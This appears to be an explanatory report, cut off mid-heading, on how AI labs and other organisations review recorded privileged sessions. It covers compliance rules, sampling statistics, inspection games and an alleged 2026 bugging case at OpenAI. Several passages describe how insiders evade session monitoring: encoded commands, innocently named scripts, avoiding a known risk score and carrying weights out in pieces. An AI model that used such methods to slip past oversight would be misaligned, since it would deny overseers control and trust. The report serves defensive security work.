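# Reviewing recorded privileged sessions: who watches, what they miss and what it costs

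## What is a recorded privileged session, and what does reviewing one involve?

A privileged session is a period of interactive work under an account that can reach sensitive systems or data. The usual example is an administrator who logs in to a server with rights that ordinary staff lack. According to the General Services Administration's *Privileged Identity Playbook* (2022), US federal agencies use "privileged user" for anyone they trust to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users cannot. At an AI company, a researcher who works directly with model weights is also a privileged user. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model. Researchers often handle them in a notebook, a document in which the user types code in short blocks called cells, runs them one at a time and sees each result underneath.

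An employee can do harm with their own privileged account, or somebody else can use it. The General Services Administration calls the first insider threat and the second account compromise. It also counts accidents, such as deleting all the data with one command, as insider threat, but those are a different problem. A bad session is one that contains misconduct or a compromise.

Many organisations record privileged sessions, but a person or a program still has to review a recording, which means judging whether the session is bad. How long the review takes depends a good deal on what the recording contains.

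### Screen video, text logs and notebook cells

The most literal form of recording is a video of the screen. According to Bravura Security's *Session monitoring*, the manual for a product that controls privileged access, the software takes one screenshot a second by default and joins them into hour-long videos. A two-hour session takes two hours to watch at normal speed. The player described in Citrix's *Open and play recordings* can cut that to 30 minutes by running at up to four times normal speed, and it highlights idle periods so that the viewer can skip them.

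Skipping the stretches when the screen is still could save more time. Bravura Security puts the average user's screen activity at no more than 10–20%, on a scale where 0% is a still screen and 100% is constant change. If that is read as a share of time, a reviewer would have at most 12 to 24 minutes of a two-hour session to watch. But the company offers the figure for planning storage, and important activity can happen while the screen is still. A notebook may show no change for twenty minutes while one cell copies a very large file.

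Many players also show a clickable list of events beside the video. An example recording in Citrix's documentation runs for 97 minutes and has 359 events, about one every 16 seconds. Spending five seconds on each event would take half an hour, slightly longer than watching the whole video at top speed. The list is much more useful to a reviewer who knows what to look for than to one who has to work out whether anything is wrong.

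Text logs are easier to search and skim. Their contents vary with the type of session. Teleport, a vendor of access software, captures everything that appears in the terminal during a remote command-line session. On a remote desktop it captures the screen and the mouse but no keystrokes, and for databases it captures the queries. A log of keystrokes alone misses commands that a user prepares elsewhere and pastes in, so Bravura Security advises customers to capture the clipboard as well. The recorders in SIMP's *Session Audit*, part of an open-source toolkit for securing Linux machines, stop whenever the terminal hides what the user types, to keep passwords out of the log.

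A more serious limit is that a terminal recording shows what the user saw, which may differ from what the machine did. Teleport warns that users can hide commands by encoding them, running a script from disk or the internet, or changing the terminal's settings. It sells a second, lower-level form of recording for customers worried about this.

A notebook document contains both the inputs and the outputs of an interactive session, as Brown University explains to its users, but the researcher controls the document. Fiorito, in *Monitoring Notebook Command Logs With Static Analysis Tools*, an article for the data platform Databricks, points out that the notebook may have changed or vanished since the code ran. A reviewer therefore needs a log that the platform writes separately, and such logs can be incomplete. The one described in Databricks' *Enable verbose audit logs* holds the text of each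 cell, its execution time and its status, but the result field is empty, so a reviewer can see that a researcher printed something but not what it was. The feature is also off until an administrator turns it on. Users of Jupyter, the open-source notebook software, may have to build their own log. In *Implementing Audit Logging?*, an undated thread on its forum, a user who wanted to log executed code found no existing solution for the multi-user version.

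The time it takes to review a video is proportional to the length of the session, and for a command log it is proportional to the number of commands. For notebook code, it depends mostly on how difficult the code is, so ten dense cells can take longer to understand than a hundred trivial ones.

### Three uses of a recording

Much of a recording's value comes from uses that need no routine review, such as reconstructing an incident. When an administrator comes under suspicion, Bravura Security suggests playing back all of that person's activity to find improper actions, gather evidence for a dismissal or a court case, and reverse harmful changes. By then, investigators know whose sessions to open because of something outside the recording, such as a tip, an outage or a stolen file that turns up for sale. They have few sessions to watch, so they can watch them slowly.

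A separate use of recordings is to prove compliance, for which an auditor mostly wants evidence that the record is complete and has not been tampered with. The software described in Okta's *Session recording* signs its logs so that an attacker cannot alter one unnoticed. Teleport has a mode that ends the session if it cannot record an event, and Citrix keeps a history of who played each recording and when. An organisation can have all these features without anyone judging what the sessions contain, unless the compliance rule also requires review.

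Recordings need routine review only when they are used to detect misconduct that nobody has reported. Without a tip to identify a session, somebody has to keep looking through sessions that are nearly all harmless.

Official American guidance tends to treat session recording as a tool for investigation. The session audit control in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers the capture of keystrokes, websites and file transfers on top of ordinary event logging. NIST expects organisations to use it in well-defined situations, such as when they suspect a specific individual. A separate control, on audit records in general, requires routine review for "inappropriate or unusual activity". FedRAMP, which sets security baselines for cloud services that the government uses, includes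 that general review in every baseline listed in its *Audit and Accountability (AU)* and session audit in none. A lab that records all of its researchers to find a leak it does not yet know about is using recordings for a purpose that goes beyond this guidance.

### Watching live or reviewing afterwards

Someone watching a session live can step in, which a later reviewer cannot do. A US Defense Department requirement for operating systems, which STIG Viewer (2016) reproduces, gives this as the reason for real-time monitoring. Bravura Security lets a live reviewer terminate the session. If a researcher has begun copying weights to an outside address, terminating the session may prevent their loss, whereas a reviewer who opens the recording the next morning can only revoke access and start an investigation.

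The drawback of watching a session live is that the watcher can't fast-forward. Two hours of work take two hours to watch, most of it thinking, typing and waiting, and the watcher has to judge each action before seeing where it leads. A later reviewer can start from the end, see which files the session produced and work backwards.

Many products support both. In Delinea's *Viewing Recorded Sessions*, a session's status changes from "live" to "recorded" and then, if the vendor's AI has transcribed and assessed the video, to "analyzed". Reviewing a session afterwards depends on the recording surviving. In its asynchronous mode, Teleport writes the recording to the local disk and uploads it when the session ends, which the company admits leaves more chance for someone to alter or delete it.

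### Reviewing one two-hour notebook session

In an invented but ordinary session, a researcher opens a notebook at 14:00 and closes it at 16:00, and the lab has a log of every cell with its output.

In the opening minutes, the researcher imports some libraries and sets a few variables, including the path of an output folder. The reviewer checks whose account this is and finds the access request that the lab approved.

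At 14:05 the researcher loads a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights from one point in training. The reviewer has to check whether this is the model named in the request or a newer one from the next directory.

For the next hour and a quarter, the researcher inspects tensors, the arrays of numbers that store the weights. He prints their shapes, plots the distribution of values in a few layers, and runs the same cell nine times with small changes. This work makes up most of the log, and it is dull. The reviewer can skim it, as long as she notices if a variable that held three layers now holds all of them.

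At 15:20 the researcher writes three files: a chart, a table of statistics and eight gigabytes of tensors. The command that saves the tensors gives their destination only as a variable name, so the reviewer has to go back to the first cells to learn where they went. Fiorito describes the same problem with passwords. A user reads a credential into a variable in one command and writes it to a file in another, and a text search of individual commands misses the connection. His remedy is to put the commands in order, group them into sessions and let a program trace the data from cell to cell.

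Then, at 15:40, a cell runs a script from the researcher's home folder. The log holds the name of the script and one word of output, "done".

Nothing here is a violation on its face. Saving a few layers separately is a sensible way to avoid reloading an enormous checkpoint every morning. It is also how someone might carry a model out in pieces. The recording alone cannot settle which of these happened, and the reviewer needs four things from elsewhere:

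- **The project.** If the team studies those particular layers, the eight gigabytes have an explanation.
- **The approved purpose.** A researcher may belong to the right project and still have permission only to run the model, or only to read statistics from it.
- **The usual tools.** If the whole team calls that script every day to back up its charts, the reviewer can move on. If it appeared yesterday, she has to open it, and hope that it is still the version that ran.
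- **Where the files went.** This often takes storage and network logs, because the copying may happen outside the notebook.

Whether a download looks malicious depends mostly on where the file goes next. Bravura Security gives the example of an administrator who downloads a sensitive file. If he looks at it briefly and deletes it, as people do when troubleshooting, the action is innocuous. If he copies it to a USB stick or emails it to a private account, it looks malicious. The first half of the recording is the same in both cases. The company therefore suggests recording the entire desktop, but by default its software limits screenshots and keystrokes to the terminal to protect the user's privacy, so the recording can miss what he did with the file.

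A reviewer who knows the team might clear this session in ten minutes. A reviewer from a central security office, who has to look up the project, read the script and query the storage logs, might need forty and still be unsure. Both figures are guesses. She could ask the researcher, but a dishonest researcher would probably give the same answer as an honest one, and would then know that someone was checking.

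### An example lab, and four measures of detection

Scale changes the problem of review, so we calculate with a hypothetical lab where 500 researchers each run two two-hour sessions per working day, 230 days a year. The lab produces 230,000 sessions and 460,000 hours of recordings annually. We count a full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one full-time employee for a year, as 1,400 hours of actual reviewing. All of these figures are assumptions, and a real lab may give far fewer people access to its weights.

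Storage is a minor matter for such a lab, but people's attention is scarce. Bravura Security's formula for raw video gives about 62 terabytes for a full year, assuming 10% screen activity. If the day's 1,000 sessions are spread evenly across eight hours, 250 are open at any moment, and watching them live would take 250 people if each followed one screen.

The lab will therefore want some method, human or automatic, that picks out the sessions worth a closer look. Suppose that 10 of the year's sessions are bad and that the method flags 2,308 sessions in all:

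| | Bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 2,300 | 2,308 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 227,690 | 227,692 |
| Total | 10 | 229,990 | 230,000 |

The base rate is the share of all sessions that are bad, here 10 in 230,000, or one in 23,000. Recall is the share of bad sessions that the method flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless sessions that it flags, here 2,300 of 229,990, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged sessions that are bad, here 8 of 2,308, or about 0.35%.

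If a method catches 80% of bad sessions and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless ones, a reviewer will still open nearly 290 flagged sessions for each bad one they find, because so few of the lab's sessions are bad. If 1,000 of the lab's sessions were bad, the same recall and false-positive rate would mean that about 26% of the flagged sessions were bad.

In practice the lab could fill in only part of this table. By investigating every flagged session, it can learn, more or less, that 8 were bad and 2,300 were not, which gives it the precision. The two bad sessions that the method missed are among 227,690 harmless ones that nobody opened. The lab therefore cannot calculate the recall or the base rate, and cannot tell whether there were ten bad sessions in total or a hundred.

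## Who watches the recordings, and how often?

Organisations mostly decide for themselves how many recorded sessions to review. Three well-known sets of security rules require log reviews, but none of these requirements mentions recordings of whole sessions. The rules are the NIST catalogue, which US federal agencies follow; the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), for companies that handle card payments; and the standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), for operators of the power grid. They apply only to peripheral parts of an AI lab's work, such as taking card payments or selling a cloud service to the government, so a lab that wanted a rule for reviewing notebook sessions would have to borrow one.

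### What the rules require

NIST's general control on log review, AU-6, requires an organisation to "review and analyze system audit records" at a frequency the organisation sets. Weekly or yearly review satisfies the wording, as long as the organisation specified that frequency. The organisation also decides which activity counts as inappropriate or unusual, and who is told about the findings. FedRAMP specifies such details for a few other logging controls, but for AU-6 it only refers cloud providers to its separate rules on detecting and responding to vulnerabilities.

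AU-6 requires an organisation to adjust the amount of review when law enforcement, intelligence or other credible information shows that the risk has changed. Such information would presumably include news of an arrest at a rival lab.

AU-14, the control on session recording, is weaker. It requires an organisation to be able to record or view sessions in circumstances the organisation defines, and to consult lawyers about doing so. An organisation can meet both requirements without anyone watching the recordings.

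NIST allows organisations to use software to help with log review, and FedRAMP's two stricter baselines require them to. The requirement is to "integrate" review, analysis and reporting using automated mechanisms, which leaves open whether a program may clear a log that no person has looked at. A more specific control, AU-6(8), calls for a full-text analysis of logged privileged commands on a separate system. Of the logging controls, it comes closest to reading what a researcher typed into a notebook, but no FedRAMP baseline includes it.

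PCI DSS is stricter about timing. Companies must review the logs of several kinds of events and systems every day, according to *To which devices does PCI DSS Requirement 10.4.2 apply?*, a note from PCI SSC, the council that publishes the standard. For everything else, which might include print servers, stock-control systems and some workstations, the company sets the frequency through a risk analysis. At some companies, every system covered by the standard requires daily log review.

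WithPCI's *10.4 Audit logs are reviewed to identify anomalies or suspicious activity*, an unofficial copy of the standard, lists sub-requirements that also oblige companies to use automated mechanisms for the review and to address any anomalies it finds. Automation was only recommended until 31 March 2025 and has been compulsory since. According to the guidance that WithPCI reproduces, logs contain so much data that manual review is difficult "even for one or two systems". The guidance describes the software as picking out the events that need review, so a person presumably still looks at those.

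To find out whether the daily review happens, an assessor reads the company's procedures, observes the process and interviews staff. The guidance recommends checking every day, including holidays.

NERC requires much less. A grid operator must review "a summarization or sampling of logged events" at least every 15 calendar days to find undetected incidents, according to *CIP-007-6 4.4* on myctrl.tools. The operator decides what goes into the summary or sample, and the requirement doesn't set a minimum size or specify whether the reviewer must be a person.

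This periodic review backs up a separate system of real-time alerts. NERC's *CIP-007-6* guidance suggests alerts for events such as failed logins to critical accounts, logins to certain accounts outside business hours, and administrative tasks by an unauthorised user. For the periodic review, it suggests looking at events that staff do not fully understand, or that would flood the alerting system. The actions of a researcher who steals weights under their own account could easily fall into the second group, because the researcher is allowed to log in, load the model and save files, and alerts on all of those actions would go off all day.

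Auditors can more easily check that a review took place than that it was done well. NERC accepts as evidence a description of the review, any findings, and a dated document showing that it happened. It grades violations by how late the review is. An operator that misses one deadline but finishes within 22 days of the previous review commits a lower-severity violation, and one that misses two or more intervals commits a high-severity one. Operators must keep the evidence of review for three years but the logs for only 90 days. An auditor who arrives a year later may therefore find a dated note that the reviewer saw nothing suspicious but have no logs to check it against.

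NERC is revising these standards. Its *Errata and Supplemental Petition for Approval* lists CIP-007-7 among its proposals, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved 11 modified standards in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). The changes take effect on 1 April 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). FERC expects them to help operators adopt virtualisation, which means running several simulated computers on one physical machine.

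| Rule | What the organisation must review | How often | Role of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AU-6 | Audit records | The organisation chooses | Compulsory in FedRAMP's two stricter baselines |
| NIST AU-14 | Nothing; it needs only the ability to record or view sessions | No interval | No mention |
| PCI DSS 10.4 | Audit logs | Daily for the listed events and systems; the company chooses for the rest | Compulsory |
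| NERC CIP-007-6 R4.4 | A summary or sample of logged events | At least every 15 days | No mention |

### The same rules at the example lab

The example lab produces about 9,500 sessions in 15 days. If it borrowed NERC's wording, it could comply by having a security officer read a one-page summary of hours per user and gigabytes saved, without anyone judging whether a particular session was bad. It could also comply by reviewing ten random sessions every 15 days, which is about 250 a year, or roughly 0.1% of the total.

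Following PCI DSS would mean checking all 1,000 sessions each working day, with software doing the first pass. A program with the recall and false-positive rate assumed earlier would flag about ten sessions a day for someone to follow up. This is much closer to what the lab needs, but the standard's wording does not specify how good the program has to be. A program that searched for failed logins and known malware would count as an automated mechanism, but it would not flag a researcher for saving eight gigabytes of tensors.

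Under AU-6, the lab could do either of these things or something in between. So we learn very little if a company says only that it reviews its logs. We would learn more from the share of sessions that a program reads in full and the share that a person opens. NERC's examples of suitable evidence include neither number. A lab that records video could work out the second from playback histories like those Citrix's software keeps, although a person may open a recording without watching it carefully.

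### Who does the work

None of the three review requirements assigns the work to a particular department. NIST does not specify who receives the findings, and NERC's guidance refers only to "designated responders" for alerts.

The security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives an organisation's security alerts and decides how to respond, is an obvious candidate for reviewing recordings. Flagged sessions can join its analysts' existing queue, but the analysts know as little about a researcher's project as the central reviewer in the notebook example.

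The system's owner, who at a lab might be the head of the research team, would already know the project well, but they work with the researcher every day and may find it hard to suspect them. They might also tell the researcher about the review, innocently or not. Team heads often have privileged access themselves, so someone else would have to review their sessions.

Insider-risk staff, who investigate employees, are better able to keep an inquiry confidential and to involve lawyers or the personnel department. Having them review ordinary sessions would be expensive, so it makes more sense to send them only the few that a first reviewer cannot explain. Internal auditors can check that these reviews and referrals happen, but auditing the process does not replace reviewing the sessions.

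Whoever reviews the recordings, the people under review should not control the evidence. FedRAMP's two stricter baselines allow only a chosen subset of privileged users to manage logging. The strictest also requires the organisation to store logs on a physically different system and specify what each role may do with them. NIST offers two further controls that FedRAMP's baselines omit. One gives chosen users read-only access to logs, and the other requires two people to approve moving or deleting specified logs. At a lab, a researcher who administers the team's notebook server should have no rights over the server's logs. Reviewers should be monitored too, because the recordings they can open may show unreleased research.

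### The case against an OpenAI engineer

In October 2026, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with using a hidden device to intercept conversations in an executive conference room. The case involves a microphone rather than a privileged session, but published accounts give unusual detail about when a frontier lab looked at an employee's records and what they contained. The charges are allegations, and the engineer's lawyer has said he will contest the emerging narrative about his client. OpenAI says it has no indication that the engineer improperly accessed or copied model weights, source code or customer data.

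A physical search turned up the device. The Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team found it on 30 September, folded in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* attributes the find to a security sweep, and India TV News' *Saudi man planted recording device at OpenAI HQ in US* calls it a routine sweep for bugs. The Los Angeles Times mentions no log or alert that prompted the search. On this evidence, investigators used the engineer's records to identify him and build a case after the search, not to find the device.

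Some of those records were already weeks old. The engineer had asked an AI productivity agent about meeting-room calendars for about a month, until 16 September, according to the FBI complaint described in *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* (2026). His last query came about 12 days before the device was installed, on or about 28 September. Security cameras also filmed him near the conference room nearly a dozen times in September, although he had no authority to use it, according to the Associated Press story in The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). Prosecutors later cited his internal searches about meetings between OpenAI and Saudi officials, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with*.

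A reviewer who read the queries in time might have prevented the bugging, but an employee who asks about a meeting room usually wants to hold a meeting. If each of the example lab's 500 researchers looked up one room a week, they would make 23,000 such queries in a year. Walking past a conference room is even more common. Knowing about the hidden recorder makes the engineer's behaviour look much worse, but a reviewer in mid-September would not have known about it.

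The queries and the footage together are more suspicious than either alone. For such cases, FedRAMP's strictest baseline includes a NIST control under which an organisation correlates its logs with information from monitoring physical access. A program could have looked for people who asked where executives meet and then kept appearing near a room they could not book. But somebody would have had to think of that combination beforehand and decide that innocent employees rarely match it.

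A review of staff sessions would probably not have found the most incriminating questions. Prosecutors allege that between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account associated with the engineer's wife to ask how to build, hide and remotely access an audio recorder. According to Tom's Guide, some prompts mentioned a network address that matched the device in the conference room. The public filing does not identify the chatbot. An employer that recorded everything its staff did on its own systems could still miss preparations made on a private account.

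The conference room had no camera when the device was put in. OpenAI added a camera after finding the device, and on 5 October the camera filmed the engineer checking behind the television. On the same day, staff found a second, similar device in a bag he had left unattended. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI was watching one place for one purpose, which resembles the targeted use that NIST has in mind for session audit.

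OpenAI says its models helped it understand the device, trace its origin and identify the employee. In its public statement, OpenAI does not explain which records the models read or how much of the work people did. Even if the models did most of it, the task was much easier than routine review because OpenAI already knew that somebody had planted a recorder and roughly where to look.

The alleged recording may have gone on for longer than the two days between 28 and 30 September. A December report, Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026), describes dozens of recordings of meetings and conversations, with AI-generated transcripts of some of them sorted by date and content. The report may be unreliable, because Focal News is a small local outlet and dates the planting of the device to 5 October, when OpenAI already had it according to the other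 accounts. If the report is right about the recordings, earlier bugging went unnoticed while the company was collecting records of the engineer's activity. If any of that bugging happened before July, an organisation that kept logs for only NERC's 90 days would have lost the matching records by the time it started looking.

OpenAI presents the case as an example of how AI can help against insider threats. In the statement quoted by the newspapers, the company does not say how many of its employees' sessions anyone reviews, or how often.

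## How much does reviewing a sample of sessions catch?

A lab that reviews only some of its sessions can estimate its chance of finding a bad one if it guesses how many are bad and how often a reviewer recognises one. The chance is often low. Suppose ten of the example lab's sessions in a year were bad, and the lab reviewed ten random sessions every 15 days, which would satisfy NERC's wording. Even if its reviewers never missed anything, the lab would have about a 1% chance of catching at least one of the ten.

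### The detection formula

Suppose the lab picks a share f of its sessions at random, and a reviewer who opens a bad session recognises it with probability d, the reviewer sensitivity. The lab catches a particular bad session only if both things happen, which has probability fd. It misses that session with probability 1 − fd, and it misses all of k bad sessions with probability of about (1 − fd)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about

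1 − (1 − fd)^k

A 2% sample of the example lab's year is 4,600 sessions. It gives these chances of catching at least one bad session:

| Bad sessions in the year | Reviewers never miss (d = 1) | Reviewers recognise 70% (d = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 100 | 87% | 76% |

The 0.7 is a guess at how often a person spots a rare breach. With that value, the lab would have to review 37% of its sessions, or about 85,000 a year, for a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten bad sessions. If only one session is bad, reviewing every session gives only a 70% chance of catching it.

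Catching one session out of ten is very useful if the same person is behind all ten, because investigators can then open the rest of that person's recordings.

The formula is approximate because the lab never draws the same session twice. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* gives an exact version that also allows for imperfect tests, and applies it to a consignment of 100 salamanders, three of them infected. If an inspector tested 50 of them with a perfect test, the simple formula would give an 87.5% chance of finding an infection and the exact one 87.9%. With 230,000 sessions, the difference is too small to notice.

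A more serious problem is that the formula assumes misses are independent. A reviewer may miss all ten sessions for the same reason, for example because the thief's script has an innocent name. Suppose that reviewers always recognise 70% of methods and never recognise the other 30%. With a 2% sample, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad sessions is about 13%, the same as the formula gives. With a 37% sample, it is 69% instead of the formula's 95%, and reviewing more sessions could raise it only to 70%.

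The lab also has to decide how to spread its sample across people. Opening all 460 sessions from each of ten randomly chosen researchers takes as much work as opening 4,600 sessions spread across the whole staff. If one thief is responsible for all ten bad sessions, the first approach has a 2% chance of including the thief, while the second has an 18% chance of including at least one bad session.

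Clumped samples also give less information. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes a correction called the design effect, equal to 1 + (b − 1)ρ, where b is the number of sessions taken from each person and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between people rather than within one person's sessions. If ρ were 0.1, the design effect for ten people with 460 sessions each would be about 47, and the 4,600 sessions would give about as much information as 98 independently chosen ones.

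### What a clean sample proves

In many years, a 2% sample will find no bad sessions. Even if reviewers never miss one they watch, finding none in 4,600 sessions is good evidence only against there being about 150 or more that year, because the sample would catch at least one of 150 about 95% of the time. It is poor evidence against 20, because a sample of this size would miss all 20 about two times in three.

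The usual shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. If an event does not occur in n cases, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from 0 to 3/n. For the lab, the upper limit is 3/4,600 of 230,000 sessions, or 150 bad sessions. If reviewers recognise only 70% of bad sessions, the limit rises to 150/0.7, or about 210.

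These figures are upper limits and may be far above the truth. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, warns that the rule can overstate how common side effects are when nobody observed them in a trial. The rule also works for subgroups. A team of 20 researchers would have about 184 of its 9,200 sessions in the sample. The upper limit for the team is 3/184 of 9,200, or 150 sessions, the same as for the whole lab, so the head of the team learns very little from a clean sample.

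A larger sample gives stronger evidence. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where 99% of people report no burglary, which is much better evidence than the same report from 10% of them. But even a full review is limited by how many bad sessions the reviewers recognise. If they opened all 230,000 sessions and recognised 70% of the bad ones, they would have a 9% chance of missing both bad sessions if there were two, so the lab could not rule out two at 95% confidence.

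Vets face the same problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of an infection without testing every cow. Vets usually pick a low level of infection, called the design prevalence, and calculate the probability that their testing would find at least one case at that level (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024, *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*). This probability is 1 − (1 − p\*·Se)^n, where p\* is the design prevalence, Se the sensitivity of the test and n the number of animals tested. With ten bad sessions among 230,000, a sensitivity of 0.7 and 4,600 reviews, the formula gives the same 13% as before.

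The probability that nothing is wrong also depends on how likely trouble was in the first place. Suppose the lab's security team believes there is a 5% chance that the year contains ten bad sessions and a 95% chance that it contains none. With a sensitivity of 0.7, a clean 2% sample lowers the chance of ten bad sessions to 4.4%, and a clean 37% sample lowers it to about 0.3%.

Meletis and colleagues describe ways to carry such a result into the next period, allowing for the chance that someone brings in a new infection. At a lab, the equivalent could be a new employee or a stolen password. The calculations usually assume that someone follows up every positive result until it is confirmed or ruled out. A lab does not meet that assumption if its reviewers note that a session looked odd and then move on.

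### Reviewing risky sessions more often

Most sessions in a random sample are ones nobody has reason to suspect. If the lab can score sessions by risk, perhaps based on which model a researcher opened and how much data they saved, it can review a larger share of the high-scoring ones.

Suppose the lab spends half its 4,600 reviews on the riskiest 5% of sessions. It then reviews 2,300 of those 11,500 sessions, or 20%. The other 2,300 reviews cover the remaining 218,500 sessions at a rate of about 1.05%. If half the bad sessions are in the risky group, the average chance of reviewing any one of them is halfway between 20% and 1.05%, or 10.5%. The benefit depends entirely on the score:

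| Where the ten bad sessions are | Chance of reviewing any one | Chance of catching at least one (d = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Five in the risky group, five outside | 10.5% on average | 55% |
| Spread at random, because the score is uninformative | 2% on average | 13% |
| All outside, because the insider knows the score | About 1% | 7% |

With a useless score, the lab detects as much as it would with purely random sampling, but a score that the insider can evade halves the chance of reviewing each bad session. Spending the whole budget on the risky group would be worse. It would raise the chance of catching at least one session to 81% in the first row, but an insider who stayed out of the group would face no review.

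The random share also lets the lab estimate what the score misses. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), has long kept the two kinds of selection separate. The IRS audits returns that look likely to owe more tax, and also audits a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, stratified by income and tax credits. It uses the random audits to estimate total underpayment, find new kinds of non-compliance and train the model that scores other returns. The random audits examine returns almost line by line, whereas the targeted audits look at specific issues.

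Random audits are unpopular because they burden honest taxpayers, and the IRS has been under pressure to cut them. Henderson and colleagues used IRS records from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could both raise money and estimate total underpayment. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised plenty of money but gave badly biased estimates of the total. Adding even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias, though without a guarantee of removing it. Their own method chooses returns at random but gives risky ones a higher probability of selection. Using these known probabilities to weight the results gives an unbiased estimate, and the audits still raise a comparable amount of money. However, the estimate varies more from one sample to another.

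The example lab could weight its results in the same way. Each bad session found in the risky group would count as 5, because the lab reviews one in five there, and each one found outside would count as 95, because it reviews one in 95. If reviewers who missed nothing found two bad sessions in the group and one outside, the lab would estimate 105 bad sessions, but without the one outside it would estimate only ten. Tax underpayment is common enough for these differences to average out over thousands of audits, but theft of model weights presumably isn't. In most years the lab could only set an upper limit. If it found no bad sessions in a random sample of 2,300 from outside the risky group, there could still be up to about 285 there, or about 400 if reviewers recognise only 70% of the bad sessions they see.

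### When the insider responds to the sampling

Unlike a virus in a herd of cows, an insider may well learn how the lab chooses sessions to review and act accordingly. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) extends statistical testing to cases where an inspector with limited resources faces an opponent who chooses whether and how to break the rules. Much of the work in this field comes from arms control and the monitoring of nuclear material.

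The smallest interesting case of the game in *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) shows why the inspector should act at random. The inspector can inspect on one of two days, and the insider wants to steal once. The insider gains 1 from a successful theft and loses 1 from a theft during an inspection. If the inspector always came on the same day, the insider would steal on the other. Any fixed rule, such as reviewing every fiftieth session, has this weakness.

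The inspector therefore has to randomise, but should favour the second day, because an insider who sees an inspection on the first day can steal on the second at no risk. The best plan is to inspect on the first day with probability 1/3 and otherwise keep the inspection for the second. An insider who steals on the first day then succeeds two times in three, for an average gain of 1/3. One who waits can steal safely one time in three and otherwise does nothing, so their average gain is also 1/3.

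If the insider could not see the inspection, the inspector would do best to flip a fair coin, and the average gain from stealing would fall to zero. A lab has this advantage as long as researchers don't know whose sessions it has reviewed. A reviewer who asks a researcher about an odd script loses some of it, because the researcher then knows the session was reviewed.

The lab can announce what share of sessions it reviews while keeping secret which ones. Von Stengel also considers an inspector who announces a randomised schedule and commits to it. When the inspection probabilities leave the insider no better off breaking the rules than obeying them, the insider obeys for as long as inspections remain. The inspector does better with this commitment than without it.

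*Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) also has the auditor move first. One example is a hospital checking who has opened patients' records. The auditor can check one of n targets and publishes the probability of checking each. The attacker knows these probabilities and picks the target with the best expected result. The auditor also sets a punishment, but harsher punishment does harm too, such as making the workplace fearful.

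An auditor generally does best by setting its checks so that the attacker expects the same gain from every target it checks, and by leaving unchecked the targets that are unattractive anyway. Suppose that stealing a new model is worth 10 to an insider, stealing an old one is worth 2, and a thief who is caught gets nothing and loses 1 as punishment. An auditor who can check only one model would check the new one with probability 11/14 (79%) and the old one otherwise. The insider's expected gain is then about 1.36 from either. A lab using this approach sets its review rates by what a session would be worth to a thief, which may differ from how suspicious the session looks.

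By the same reasoning, a small sample deters little. With a 2% sample and a sensitivity of 0.7, the insider has a 1.4% chance of detection per session, so the penalty would have to be about 70 times the gain to make a single theft unprofitable on average. If the lab reviews 20% of a group's sessions, a penalty of about six times the gain would be enough. An insider who plans to leave the country the next day may expect little penalty.

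Both von Stengel and Blocki and colleagues assume that an inspector who looks at a violation always recognises it, but a lab reviewer going through a two-hour notebook session can miss a violation or flag something harmless. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, cover games with missed violations and false alarms, but the mathematics is so difficult that satisfactory solutions exist for only a few cases. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) lists "noisy or partial verification" as an open problem for its own results.

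False alarms are another problem for many of the simpler games, which are zero-sum, meaning that whatever hurts the insider helps the inspector. *Inspector Leadership* (2009), a textbook chapter, points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms. A lab that wrongly accuses a researcher harms itself as well as the researcher.

Blocki and colleagues also assume that outsiders, such as journalists or the government, discover the violations that the auditor missed. A hospital may hear about a missed violation from an angry patient, but a lab may never find out that a thief is quietly using a copy of its weights, so it might not learn that its review rates were too low.

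A follow-up paper, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), models auditors who can each check only certain targets, as when managers audit their own staff. The model fits a lab whose team heads review their own researchers, though an insider there could look for the team whose head has the least time to review.

A lab would also have to estimate what an insider gains from theft and loses from getting caught, which is hard to find out by asking. Avenhaus and Krieger need only technical quantities, such as detection probabilities, to find the schedule that detects a violation soonest. Working out whether that schedule deters anyone requires the insider's gains and losses, which they call political parameters. They say serious applications of game theory are still rare, and they found no real application in the open literature for customs patrols looking for smugglers crossing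 a strait, even though the problem is well studied. The models give good reasons to randomise reviews and keep the lab's choices hidden, but a lab cannot use them to determine whether reviewing 2% is enough.

### One theft or many small ones

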